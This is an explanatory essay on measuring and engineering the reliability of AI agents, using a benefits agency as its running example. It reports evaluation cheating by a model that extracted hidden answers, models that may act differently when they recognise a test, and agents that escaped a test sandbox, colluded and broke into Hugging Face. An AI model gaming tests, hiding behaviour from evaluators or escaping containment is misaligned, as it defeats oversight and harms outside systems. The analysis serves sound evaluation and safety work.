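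People who misuse a system on purpose also break the assumption about the mix of inputs, because they choose their inputs and can keep trying. If a harmful request works once in 10,000 attempts on average, someone who sends it 30,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The calculation is the same as for a test with zero failures, and automation makes 30,000 attempts easy. A company can limit the number of attempts per account, but its safety claim then depends on that limit as well as on the model.

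Updates violate the assumption that the system stays the same. If the vendor updated its model monthly and the benefits agency graded another 30,000 claims after each update, the graders would always be busy. The agency could instead use the old results as a prior and count each old claim as, say, half a new one. It would then need only 15,000 new claims, but it would have to justify that weight. There is no safe default, because a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removes.

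### Stress tests

Engineers who can't wait for failures to occur often try to provoke them. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to do this with AI: running more tasks in the same time, feeding in corrupted or hostile data, and disturbing the environment, for instance by making tools fail. In an example they cite, researchers attacked an image classifier with increasing amounts of deliberate noise while retraining it. Statistical models tracked the discovery of faults better when they accounted for the noise and the training settings. The experiment also recorded how accuracy fell and recovered, which is more informative than a single score.

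It is hard to infer how often a system will fail in normal use from how often it fails under stress. An engineer who tests a motor at high temperature may have a physical law that relates heat to wear. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no such stress factor, because specific combinations of events cause its failures, and they regard stress testing mainly as an aid to debugging. A language model may well get steadily worse as scans get fainter, and the benefits agency could use that relationship to estimate failures in normal use, but it would have to establish the relationship by experiment.

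Concentrating tests on hard cases weakens the evidence about claims as a whole. Suppose 5% of claims have faint scans, and the agency spends half of its 30,000 tests on them. It will learn far more about faint scans, but only 15,000 tests are left for the other 95% of claims. If no failures occur, the upper bound on the failure rate for all claims rises from 1 to 1.9 per 10,000. The agency should look for faults where it expects them, but it also needs an ordinary random sample to support a conclusion about all applicants.

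### Learning from repairs

Reliability-growth models use the record of past failures and repairs to estimate how reliable a program has become. They work reasonably well for modest targets, but reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the most frequent faults show up first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from a military-style command and control system. By its 40th failure, the testers had run it for 6,380 units of time and could expect 289 units before the next failure. By the 130th, they had run it for 74,364 units and could expect 1,054. Almost 12 times as much testing had made the program less than four times as reliable. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

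Butler and Finelli used data on six programs to estimate how long an aircraft system would take to reach the aviation target under such a model. One program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on 0.08% after six repairs. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Estimates for the six programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Even these estimates assume that the trend holds far beyond the data.

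Pan and colleagues would count retraining an AI model or tightening its permissions as a repair and compare failure rates before and after. This is sensible, but most growth models assume that repairs work, or at least that bad ones average out. A programmer who corrects one line of the benefits office's mailing software can see which other functions use that line, whereas retraining can change a model's answers on claims unrelated to the original fault.

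### Better statistics for benchmarks

NIST has addressed a less extreme version of the problem, which is how to draw sound conclusions from an ordinary benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) uses generalised linear mixed models, which can estimate how hard each question is and how much of the variation in scores comes from the questions rather than other sources. According to Future Ethics' *We Don't Measure AI As Well As We Think We Do*, the work covers 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks of science, reasoning and multilingual questions.

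Executive Gov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* lists the faults that NIST's guidance aims to correct: hidden assumptions, confusion between different measures of performance, and uncertainty that testers fail to quantify. All three matter to a buyer such as the benefits agency, which wants to know how a model will handle claims that nobody has filed yet. A model's score on 200 fixed questions describes exactly how it did on those questions only. If the score depends heavily on which questions the testers picked, the agency should ask for new ones, because running the same 200 again will not help.

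A small test can't show that a failure rate is very low, even with better statistics. If an agent answers all 200 questions on a test correctly, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1.5%, or 150 failures in 10,000. A statistical model can lower that bound only by adding assumptions, such as how difficulty varies from question to question.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

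With a language model, unlike a copier, testers can often measure the probability of a bad answer to a given request, even when the answer they got was fine. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability. The paper's method measures it for each request in a small test, then uses the highest values to project how high the probability will get among many more requests.

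The projection relies on a regularity in the extremes. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that −ln Q(n) shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold, and they fit this trend to the ten highest values in the test. Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one request in 1,000 has one above one in 10,000. Then −ln Q has dropped from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two-thirds. Continuing the trend gives

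| Requests | Elicitation probability that one of them should exceed |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

The first two rows are the invented measurements, and the others are forecasts. A tester who saw no bad answers in 1,000 requests would learn from the forecasts that some requests in a large deployment may produce bad answers fairly often.

The group tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the method used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, the share was 72%, and the forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the values instead of only the highest ones, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Forecasts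 that are too low are dangerous because they can lead a developer to release a model that will misbehave.

Most of these experiments used the probability of one particular sentence or keyword, which a computer can calculate directly. Harmful instructions can take many forms, so the group also ran a smaller experiment, sampling at least 100 answers to each request and checking them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time. The method also worked fairly well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist shutdown, though a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in a real task.

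Jones and colleagues projected to at most a thousand times as many requests as they tested, from hundreds to hundreds of thousands, while popular services receive billions a day. They assumed that the mix of requests stays the same and that attackers do not adapt to the model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they tested only its models.

For the benefits agency, a forecast that could be wrong by a factor of ten is too rough to establish a failure rate of one in 10,000, because the true rate might be one in 1,000. The forecast would be more useful as an early warning. The agency could keep a set of practice claims from eligible people, run the agent on each one many times after every update, and record how often it recommends denial. If the highest denial rate for any claim rises from one in 1,000 runs to one in 50, the agency has reason to hold back the update before an eligible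 applicant gets a denial letter.

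## Can the tests themselves be trusted?

The benefits agency's 30,000-claim test is worth running only if the graders mark the answers correctly and the agent behaves in the test as it would in the office. Researchers call a test valid for a purpose when its scores support the conclusions people draw from them. In 2026, several widely used AI tests proved less valid than their users had assumed. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in one coding benchmark were broken, and the research organisation Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in its own mathematics benchmark.

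Grading errors matter more as targets get stricter. If graders wrongly record a failure in one of every 1,000 claims, a perfect agent will appear to make about 30 wrongful denials in 30,000 claims. The agency can correct this with little work by having a second examiner check each recorded failure. Errors in the agent's favour are harder to find, because somebody would have to recheck the thousands of answers marked correct.

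### Faulty and leaked tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a fault and repairs the code, and hidden tests check the repair. OpenAI chose the tasks in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed independently by three engineers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers still found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks that one model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts.

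The most common flaw was a hidden test that required a detail missing from the task description. In one example, the tests require a function named "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the description. A programmer who fixes the fault but gives the function another name fails the tests.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If no fair solution could pass them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, leaving almost no room for real improvement over the best model at the time, which scored 80.9%.

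A model can still pass an unfair task if it has seen the answer. The tasks and their solutions are public, so they can end up in training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of these, its written reasoning mentioned a parameter that appeared in the project's later release notes but not in the task. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google about each task. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of some tasks. They had therefore seen some of the material, but this test did not measure how much that raised their scores.

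OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. Later in 2026, it audited SWE-bench Pro too and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The table compares these audits with Epoch's.

| Benchmark | Tasks reviewed | Reviewers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, all of which o3 had trouble with | At least six engineers per task | 59.4% of the 138 flawed |
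| SWE-bench Pro | 286 of 731, picked out by an automated filter | AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment; separately, five engineers per task | 200 broken according to the first review, 249 according to the second |
| FrontierMath | All 350 problems | An AI-assisted review, then people | 135 corrected, 12 removed |

Broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen in eight months from 23.3% to 80.3%, or 587 of 731 tasks. If the engineers were right that 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these probably had tests that accepted incomplete repairs, a fault the engineers found more often than the AI agents did. The model may also have copied some solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the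 benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' own histories.

The choice of tasks to review affects what an audit finds. The first audit concentrated on tasks that o3 failed, so it was bound to find mainly errors that lower scores. The second did not closely review 445 tasks. In the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, one person audited the whole set and judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range is lower than OpenAI's estimate partly because it leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass.

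Epoch AI badly underestimated the errors in its FrontierMath benchmark, a set of difficult, mostly unpublished problems written and vetted by mathematicians. Epoch wrote in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* that it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, it announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flagged problems, the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) recorded the 135 corrections and 12 removals shown in the table.

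According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), every model scored higher on the corrected problems, but the rankings stayed similar. The faulty version was therefore a reasonable guide to which models were better at mathematics, but a poor guide to how often they failed.

Correcting a benchmark's errors can change how models compare. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts re-graded several physics benchmarks. In three sets built from public sources, they attributed 148 of 152 audited cases to errors in the benchmark or its grader, and four to the model. On another set, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both scored about 47% before the audit. Afterwards they scored 79% and 76%, so the errors had lowered each model's score by about 30 points and hidden a small difference between the two.

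Auditors increasingly use AI models to find these errors, which is efficient but can leave some errors undetected. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), which describes a new mathematics benchmark, mentions four answers that the problems' authors corrected while models were taking the test. They changed three of them to the answer GPT-5.5 Pro had given. The model may well have been right, but if people recheck only the questions where a model's answer differs from the key, they will miss those where both give the same wrong answer.

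Audits can also have bugs. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes a check on whether reformatting multiple-choice questions changed a model's answers. On two benchmarks, the scoring program discarded all the format changes before the model saw them, so any finding that formatting made no difference would have been meaningless.

New, secret questions are the best protection against leaks. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, beginning with models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Epoch keeps some FrontierMath problems from OpenAI, which paid for the benchmark and has access to most of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model scored 52% on the shared problems and 42% on the withheld ones in the easier tiers, but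 25% and 55% in the hardest tier. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the comparison shows no clear sign of a leak, though it would have missed a small one. It would be easier for the benefits agency to test on claims that people filed after the vendor finished training the model.

### Passing without doing the work

If the agency tests its agent on old claims, the database may still contain the examiners' final decisions. An agent that looks them up will agree with the examiners every time, but it can't do this for new claims, which have no decisions yet. NIST calls this evaluation cheating, which it defines as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

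Cheating made one recent result almost impossible to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its usual software tasks and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depends on how it treats the cheating attempts.

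| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

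METR's usual rule of counting every cheating attempt as a failure is right for a buyer, because an agent that finds the answer key has not done the job, and the buyer's own work will have no answer key. But the rule may understate what the model can do, since the model might have solved some of the tasks without cheating if the shortcut had been closed. Someone worried about dangerous capabilities should therefore not treat 11.3 hours as an upper limit. The cheating rate is also evidence of how well the model follows its instructions, although METR believes that the wording of those instructions can affect the rate.

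NIST's testing centre, CAISI, searched its own records for cheating and has published what it learned. People could not read every record, so CAISI used several AI models as reviewers. It the first set them to flag too much and had people check what they flagged. The reviewers became more accurate once CAISI gave them each task's intended solution, because they could then more easily spot a correct answer reached by another route.

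CAISI also closed some of the loopholes. Its coding tests now run without internet access, while its cybersecurity tests allow agents to install software and visit approved sites. It also rewrote rules that had been vague or too strict. One had barred agents from looking up more information about a software vulnerability, even though CAISI thought it fair for them to study the software's source code, as human researchers do. In the same exercise, NIST found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other testers ran it without, so buyers could not directly compare their scores.

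### Recognising a test

An agent might also do better in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose an agent wrongly denies one claim in 20,000 when it recognises a test and one in 2,000 otherwise. If it recognises every test claim, it has a 22% chance of passing the 30,000-claim test, but its rate of wrongful denials in real use would be five times the agency's limit. If it never recognised the test, its chance of passing would be about one in three million.

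A longer test would not solve this problem, because the agent would recognise the extra claims too. The agency could instead run the agent on live claims for a few months while examiners decide them without seeing its recommendations. Because the files would be real and current, the agent would have fewer clues that it was being tested, though a capable enough agent might still notice that nobody acts on its output.

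METR observed "substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment" in GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a reason to take the problem seriously, but it doesn't show that the model behaved differently because it recognised a test. METR found it reassuring that the model's bad behaviour was fairly overt, since OpenAI had noticed and reported it. OpenAI also doesn't penalise what a model writes in its intermediate reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to conceal its intentions.

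Clean results from a later model would be harder to interpret. They could mean that the model behaves better, or that training has taught it to avoid detection. METR argues that ordinary testing before release cannot distinguish between these explanations, and that outsiders would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to do so. (METR's own access came with conditions: OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post, though METR says their review did not change its conclusions.)

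### When a test reaches real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. In a separate investigation that month, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The reports that preceded the Accord also covered break-ins by Anthropic's agents.

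METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. If so, the break-in began as what testers call cheating and became a security incident because the environment did not contain it.

The incident exposed at least three weaknesses in how the test was built. First, the test relied on an untested assumption that the agents were isolated. Engineers could have treated the isolation as a reliability claim and tried to break it before they ran capable agents inside. Second, the monitoring was too slow. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim made it public. Third, the zero-failure formula assumes independent tests, but 1,200 agents that exchange messages may provide little more evidence than one.

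Better containment can make a test less realistic. PYMNTS reports that the incident strengthened calls for test environments that more closely resemble real conditions while giving models fewer chances to manipulate or memorise the data. An agent with no internet access is easier to contain, but its score is a weaker guide to how it will perform in an office where it has access. A realistic copy avoids part of this trade-off. The benefits agency could give its agent a duplicate of the claims database, a mailing system that accepts letters but never sends them, and passwords that work nowhere else. If the agency connected the test to the real mailing system by mistake, applicants would receive denial letters produced by the test.

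### NIST's draft guidance

CAISI published a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on 30 January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that practices to support valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations are "only beginning to emerge". The draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, use or test AI. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

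According to ExecutiveGov, the draft asks evaluators to make results comparable, consider whether they hold outside the test, guard against cheating, report uncertainty and qualify their claims. For example, a vendor whose model scores 95% on tax questions should not advertise that figure to an office that handles disability claims. The audits and METR's result suggest that a useful report would also include the versions of the model and the benchmark, the tools and internet access the model had, how evaluators treated rule-breaking, and how many of the marked answers a person checked.

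NIST's draft has already gained some influence. NAAIMES (2026), an international network's guide to automated evaluations, refers readers to other documents, including the draft, for the special problems of testing agents. The guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results, which is what a buyer most needs help with.

CAISI took comments until 31 March 2026 and did not plan to publish them, but some groups have posted theirs, including Princeton, which asked for repeated runs. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to address evaluations used for certification and to recognise that people without technical training will rely on the results, noting that scores increasingly feed into regulatory compliance and insurance decisions. This is a fair point, since an insurer is less likely than an engineer to ask whether the test behind a score of 80% includes a hundred broken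 tasks. Civil rights groups welcomed the draft in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and hoped to see the work expanded.

The Princeton researchers made a related request in a separate submission on agent security, *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Princeton University, 2026). They asked NIST to prioritize checking the quality of benchmarks because they had found that benchmark errors distort measures of reliability, especially calibration. If an answer key is wrong, an agent that gives the right answer with 95% confidence is marked as both incorrect and overconfident.

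### Comparing test results with the field

The most direct way to check whether a test is valid is to see if it predicts what happens in use. NIST has taken steps in this direction. Its ARIA programme assesses systems under varied real-world conditions and combines experts' annotations with feedback from human testers, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) reports that the TEVV-Athlon draft would have organisations build assessments around their own objectives instead of relying on standard tests.

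The benefits agency could make the comparison itself, but wrongful denials are too rare to be a good starting measure. At a rate of one in 10,000 claims, a sample of 10,000 would contain only about one. Wrong recommendations to deny are more common, because examiners catch most of them before the agency sends a letter. Suppose the agent made 20 such errors per 10,000 claims in the test, and experienced examiners re-decide 10,000 field claims and find 60. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

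To find the cause, the agency could run the same 10,000 field claims through its test environment, using the same version of the agent and removing the final decisions from the claims. If the agent again makes about 60 wrong recommendations, the original test claims were too easy or came from a different mix of applicants, and the agency needs a better sample. If it makes only about 20, something about the test environment is helping it, such as cleaner scans, a more dependable database or signs that it is being tested. The agency should not rely on the test's results until it has identified the cause.

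## Can a system be more reliable than the model inside it?

A system can be more reliable than the model inside it if the model's errors are random or if something other than the model can catch them. In 2025, researchers used a small language model to complete a puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake by putting every move to a vote. The model alone erred roughly once in 1,000 moves. But different models often make the same mistakes, and people who review a machine's work can miss many of its errors. The benefits agency therefore can't assume that a second model or an examiner's signature will reduce 20 wrong recommendations per 10,000 claims to less than one wrongful denial.

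### Chains of steps

If each step succeeds with probability p, and nothing corrects a mistake, an agent gets through n steps without an error with probability p^n.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right would finish only about 37% of 1,000-step jobs. To finish 99% of them, it could make no more than about one error in 100,000 steps.

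The formula assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, so actual reliability can be higher or lower than it predicts. A programming agent can test its code and fix the faults it finds, so an early mistake need not make the whole task fail. But a mistake that stays in the text the model reads before its next step can cause further mistakes. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long reasoning on puzzles, describes one remedy, which is to show the model only the current state at each step and discard the history.

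### Voting

Engineers who can't make one part reliable enough often install three and take the majority result, an arrangement called triple modular redundancy. Suppose three models answer the same yes-or-no question and each is wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

so voting cuts the error rate from 5% to about 0.7%.

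Common-cause failures, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent parts fail together, reduce this gain. Suppose each of the three models is wrong on 5% of questions, and a fifth of those errors are shared, so that all three are wrong together on 1% of questions. On the remaining questions, each model errs independently about 4% of the time. The majority is then wrong about 1.5% of the time, and adding voters cannot bring that below 1%.

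| | Independent errors | A fifth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| One model wrong | 5% | 5% |
| Majority of three wrong | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Majority of five wrong | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| All three wrong | 0.01% | 1.0% |

The last row matters to any agency that wants to skip human review when three models agree. All three would be wrong on one question in 8,000 if their errors were independent, but on one in 100 if a fifth of the errors were shared.

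Asking the same model three times and taking the majority answer corrects only the errors that vary between attempts. Agent A from the earlier example, which fails a random tenth of the time, would then fail 2.8% of the time, but agent B, which fails every refund request, would still fail every one. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that repeated votes from one model converge on whatever answer it gives most often. The Princeton results suggest that real agents are more like agent B.

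### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a stopover and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. In earlier tests, where a model had to produce the whole solution by itself, success rates collapsed after five or six disks (31 and 63 moves).

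The group asked the model, GPT-4.1 mini, for one move at a time. Each request included the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the position it would produce. The software repeated each request until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were very long or badly formatted, because these were often signs of confused reasoning. About one in ten answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, compared with roughly one in 1,000 shorter ones.

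If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, a rule that requires a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

p^k ÷ (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At an error rate of one in 1,000, accepting the first answer every time would leave almost no chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a two-vote lead raises the chance to 35%, and requiring a three-vote lead raises it to 99.9%. The group's full run used a three-vote lead and had no errors.

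The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. The current position contained all the information it needed, and each step had one correct answer, so software could check whether two answers matched exactly. The steps were similar, and errors rarely recurred. When the group ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. But one step in the full run took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason.

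Some of the benefits agent's work is like this, such as finding the filing date on a form, which is a small step with one right answer. The agent also has to decide which of two doctors to believe, which isn't that kind of step, and three votes for the wrong doctor may come from the same misreading. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether models could carry out a plan, not whether they could devise one, and that nobody knows which important tasks people can split into steps this small.

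One clean run proves little by itself, so the case for a high success rate rests on the measured error rates and the formula.

### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Faulty answer keys may explain some of the agreement, since two models that both answered correctly would be counted as sharing an error if the key was wrong. But newer studies have found shared errors on other tasks and with other scoring methods.

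Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, 90% of the tasks where at least one agent failed were tasks where both did. Using a different model for the second agent significantly reduced this overlap. Choosing that model from a different vendor did not significantly reduce it further, so buying from two vendors is not proof that the agents will fail independently.

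Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where φ is the average correlation between their errors. On the main set of questions φ was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in 11. (People often disagree about such sentences, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings.)

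A vote among many models can do worse than the best model alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found this with 15 models. In *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues had three models read official web pages about nine chemicals, ten times each, and list the hazard codes.

| Task | Models voting | Majority correct | Best single model correct |
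|---|---|---|---|
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Hazard codes | 3 | 89 of 90 runs | 90 of 90 runs |

The comparison slightly understates the value of voting, because researchers know which model is best only after marking the answers. A buyer who chooses one model in advance may choose badly, and voting reduces the effect of a bad choice. In the chemicals study, the weakest model failed 30 of its 90 runs and the middle one failed 7 of 87, and the vote corrected all but one of those failures.

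The one failure that got through came from the voting arrangement. A server error had removed one model's answer, leaving two voters, and the software required both to agree. Tunctürk and colleagues conclude that engineers should test the combining software like any other part, because extra voters can't compensate for its faults. They estimate that if this software failed on 5% of requests, the vote would lose most of its advantage over the middle model.

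Voting works best on problems with one right answer and many possible wrong ones. In a long calculation, the wrong answers may vary so much that the right one wins with 40% of the votes. But when models vote on whether to approve or deny an eligible person's claim, every wrong vote goes to denial, so the right answer needs more than half of the votes.

### Automatic checkers

A checker can be a second language model or an ordinary program with fixed rules. A second model can read free text, but it may share the first one's errors. When Kim and colleagues used models to grade other models, each grader overrated those less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. This happened because the grader marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) favours examining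 the reasoning behind competing answers over choosing the most common one.

A model may also check too little. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave reviewers, apparently AI models, a prompt stating how often drafts contained a wrong figure. When the stated rate was 3% but the true rate was 30%, reviewers looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the drafts went out with a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true rate, reviewers looked something up in every review and no wrong figure got through.

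Fixed rules are narrower, but they fail for different reasons than the model does. For example, the identity-number check described earlier will catch a namesake's earnings record however persuasive the agent's summary is. Pan and colleagues make the related point that a stage in a chain of agents that adds no new evidence only reprocesses what earlier stages passed on, and may lose details.

Even a good checker can produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a checker catches 90% of the agent's 20 wrong recommendations per 10,000 claims and wrongly flags 2% of the correct ones. An examiner would receive about 218 flagged claims, 18 of them with errors. The checker would miss the other two errors, which is still too many to meet the agency's target unless somebody also reviews unflagged claims.

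*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the federal food-assistance programme, supports keeping some ordinary review. As the AI's assumed detection rate rose from 60% to 100%, the number of jurisdictions meeting the study's target rose from 17 to 21 when people reviewed only flagged cases, and from 25 to 27 when they also did ordinary reviews. The study assumed its detection and correction rates rather than measuring them, but it shows why reviewers who see only flagged cases depend so heavily on the flags.

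### Limits, stops and reversals

An agency can also accept that some errors will occur and limit their effects. The simplest way is to give the agent fewer kinds of claims. If most of its mistakes concern self-employed applicants, examiners can decide those claims themselves. The agency should choose which claims to exclude by features such as employment status, rather than rely on the agent to flag them, because the agents in the Princeton study were poor at telling which of their own answers were wrong.

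For the work that remains, Pan and colleagues recommend a separate gate that the agent cannot switch off and that inspects every tool call, outgoing message and change to a record before it takes effect. If one agent delegates to another, the gate should check each important action against the original authorisation, since permissions can become unclear as agents summarise them for each other. Responses to suspicious actions should escalate with severity, from extra logging to pausing, asking a person, blocking the action and isolating the system. Pan and colleagues do not measure how many failures each control prevents.

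Reversible actions are particularly useful against common-cause failures, where voting is weakest. Suppose the benefits agency holds every denial letter for a week. At two million claims a year, with six in ten denied, about 23,000 letters would be waiting at any time. If an outdated income limit made 1% of them wrong, examiners who decided again on a random 300 of those claims would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The agency could then withdraw all of the roughly 230 wrongful denials before anybody received a letter. The same sample would almost certainly miss a scattered error that affects one claim in 10,000.

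Stopping the agent is safe only if someone has planned what happens next. About 38,000 claims arrive each week, so switching it off entirely would soon create a backlog, and applicants who can't work would wait longer for money. Stopping it only for claims near the income limit would do less harm. The agency also needs to practise stopping the agent, since it won't know how long that takes until staff have tried it.

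### How often human reviewers catch errors

The examiner's signature is the agency's last check before a letter goes out. Its value depends on how prone examiners are to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a similar pattern among 223 healthcare professionals, who were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

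The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI system's mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a more favourable view of AI. If an examiner can accept a recommendation with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it, the agency should expect more errors to go uncorrected.

Automation bias is stronger in some settings than in others. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found a clear benefit from an assistant that helped people check the paperwork in cases where a court may rule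 against a debtor who has not responded. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and review time fell by more than 25%. These figures compare people with and without the assistant, and do not measure what share of the assistant's mistakes people caught.

Benefits examiners are experts doing familiar work, so they may do better than the radiologists, but they would also have more reason to trust the machine. If 20 in 10,000 recommendations are wrong, an examiner who signs 25 decisions a day would see an error about once every 20 working days, after hundreds of correct recommendations. To meet the agency's target, examiners must miss fewer than about 4.5% of these errors. If they missed as many as the most experienced radiologists did, about 11 wrongful denials per 10,000 claims would get through.

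### What happens as volume grows

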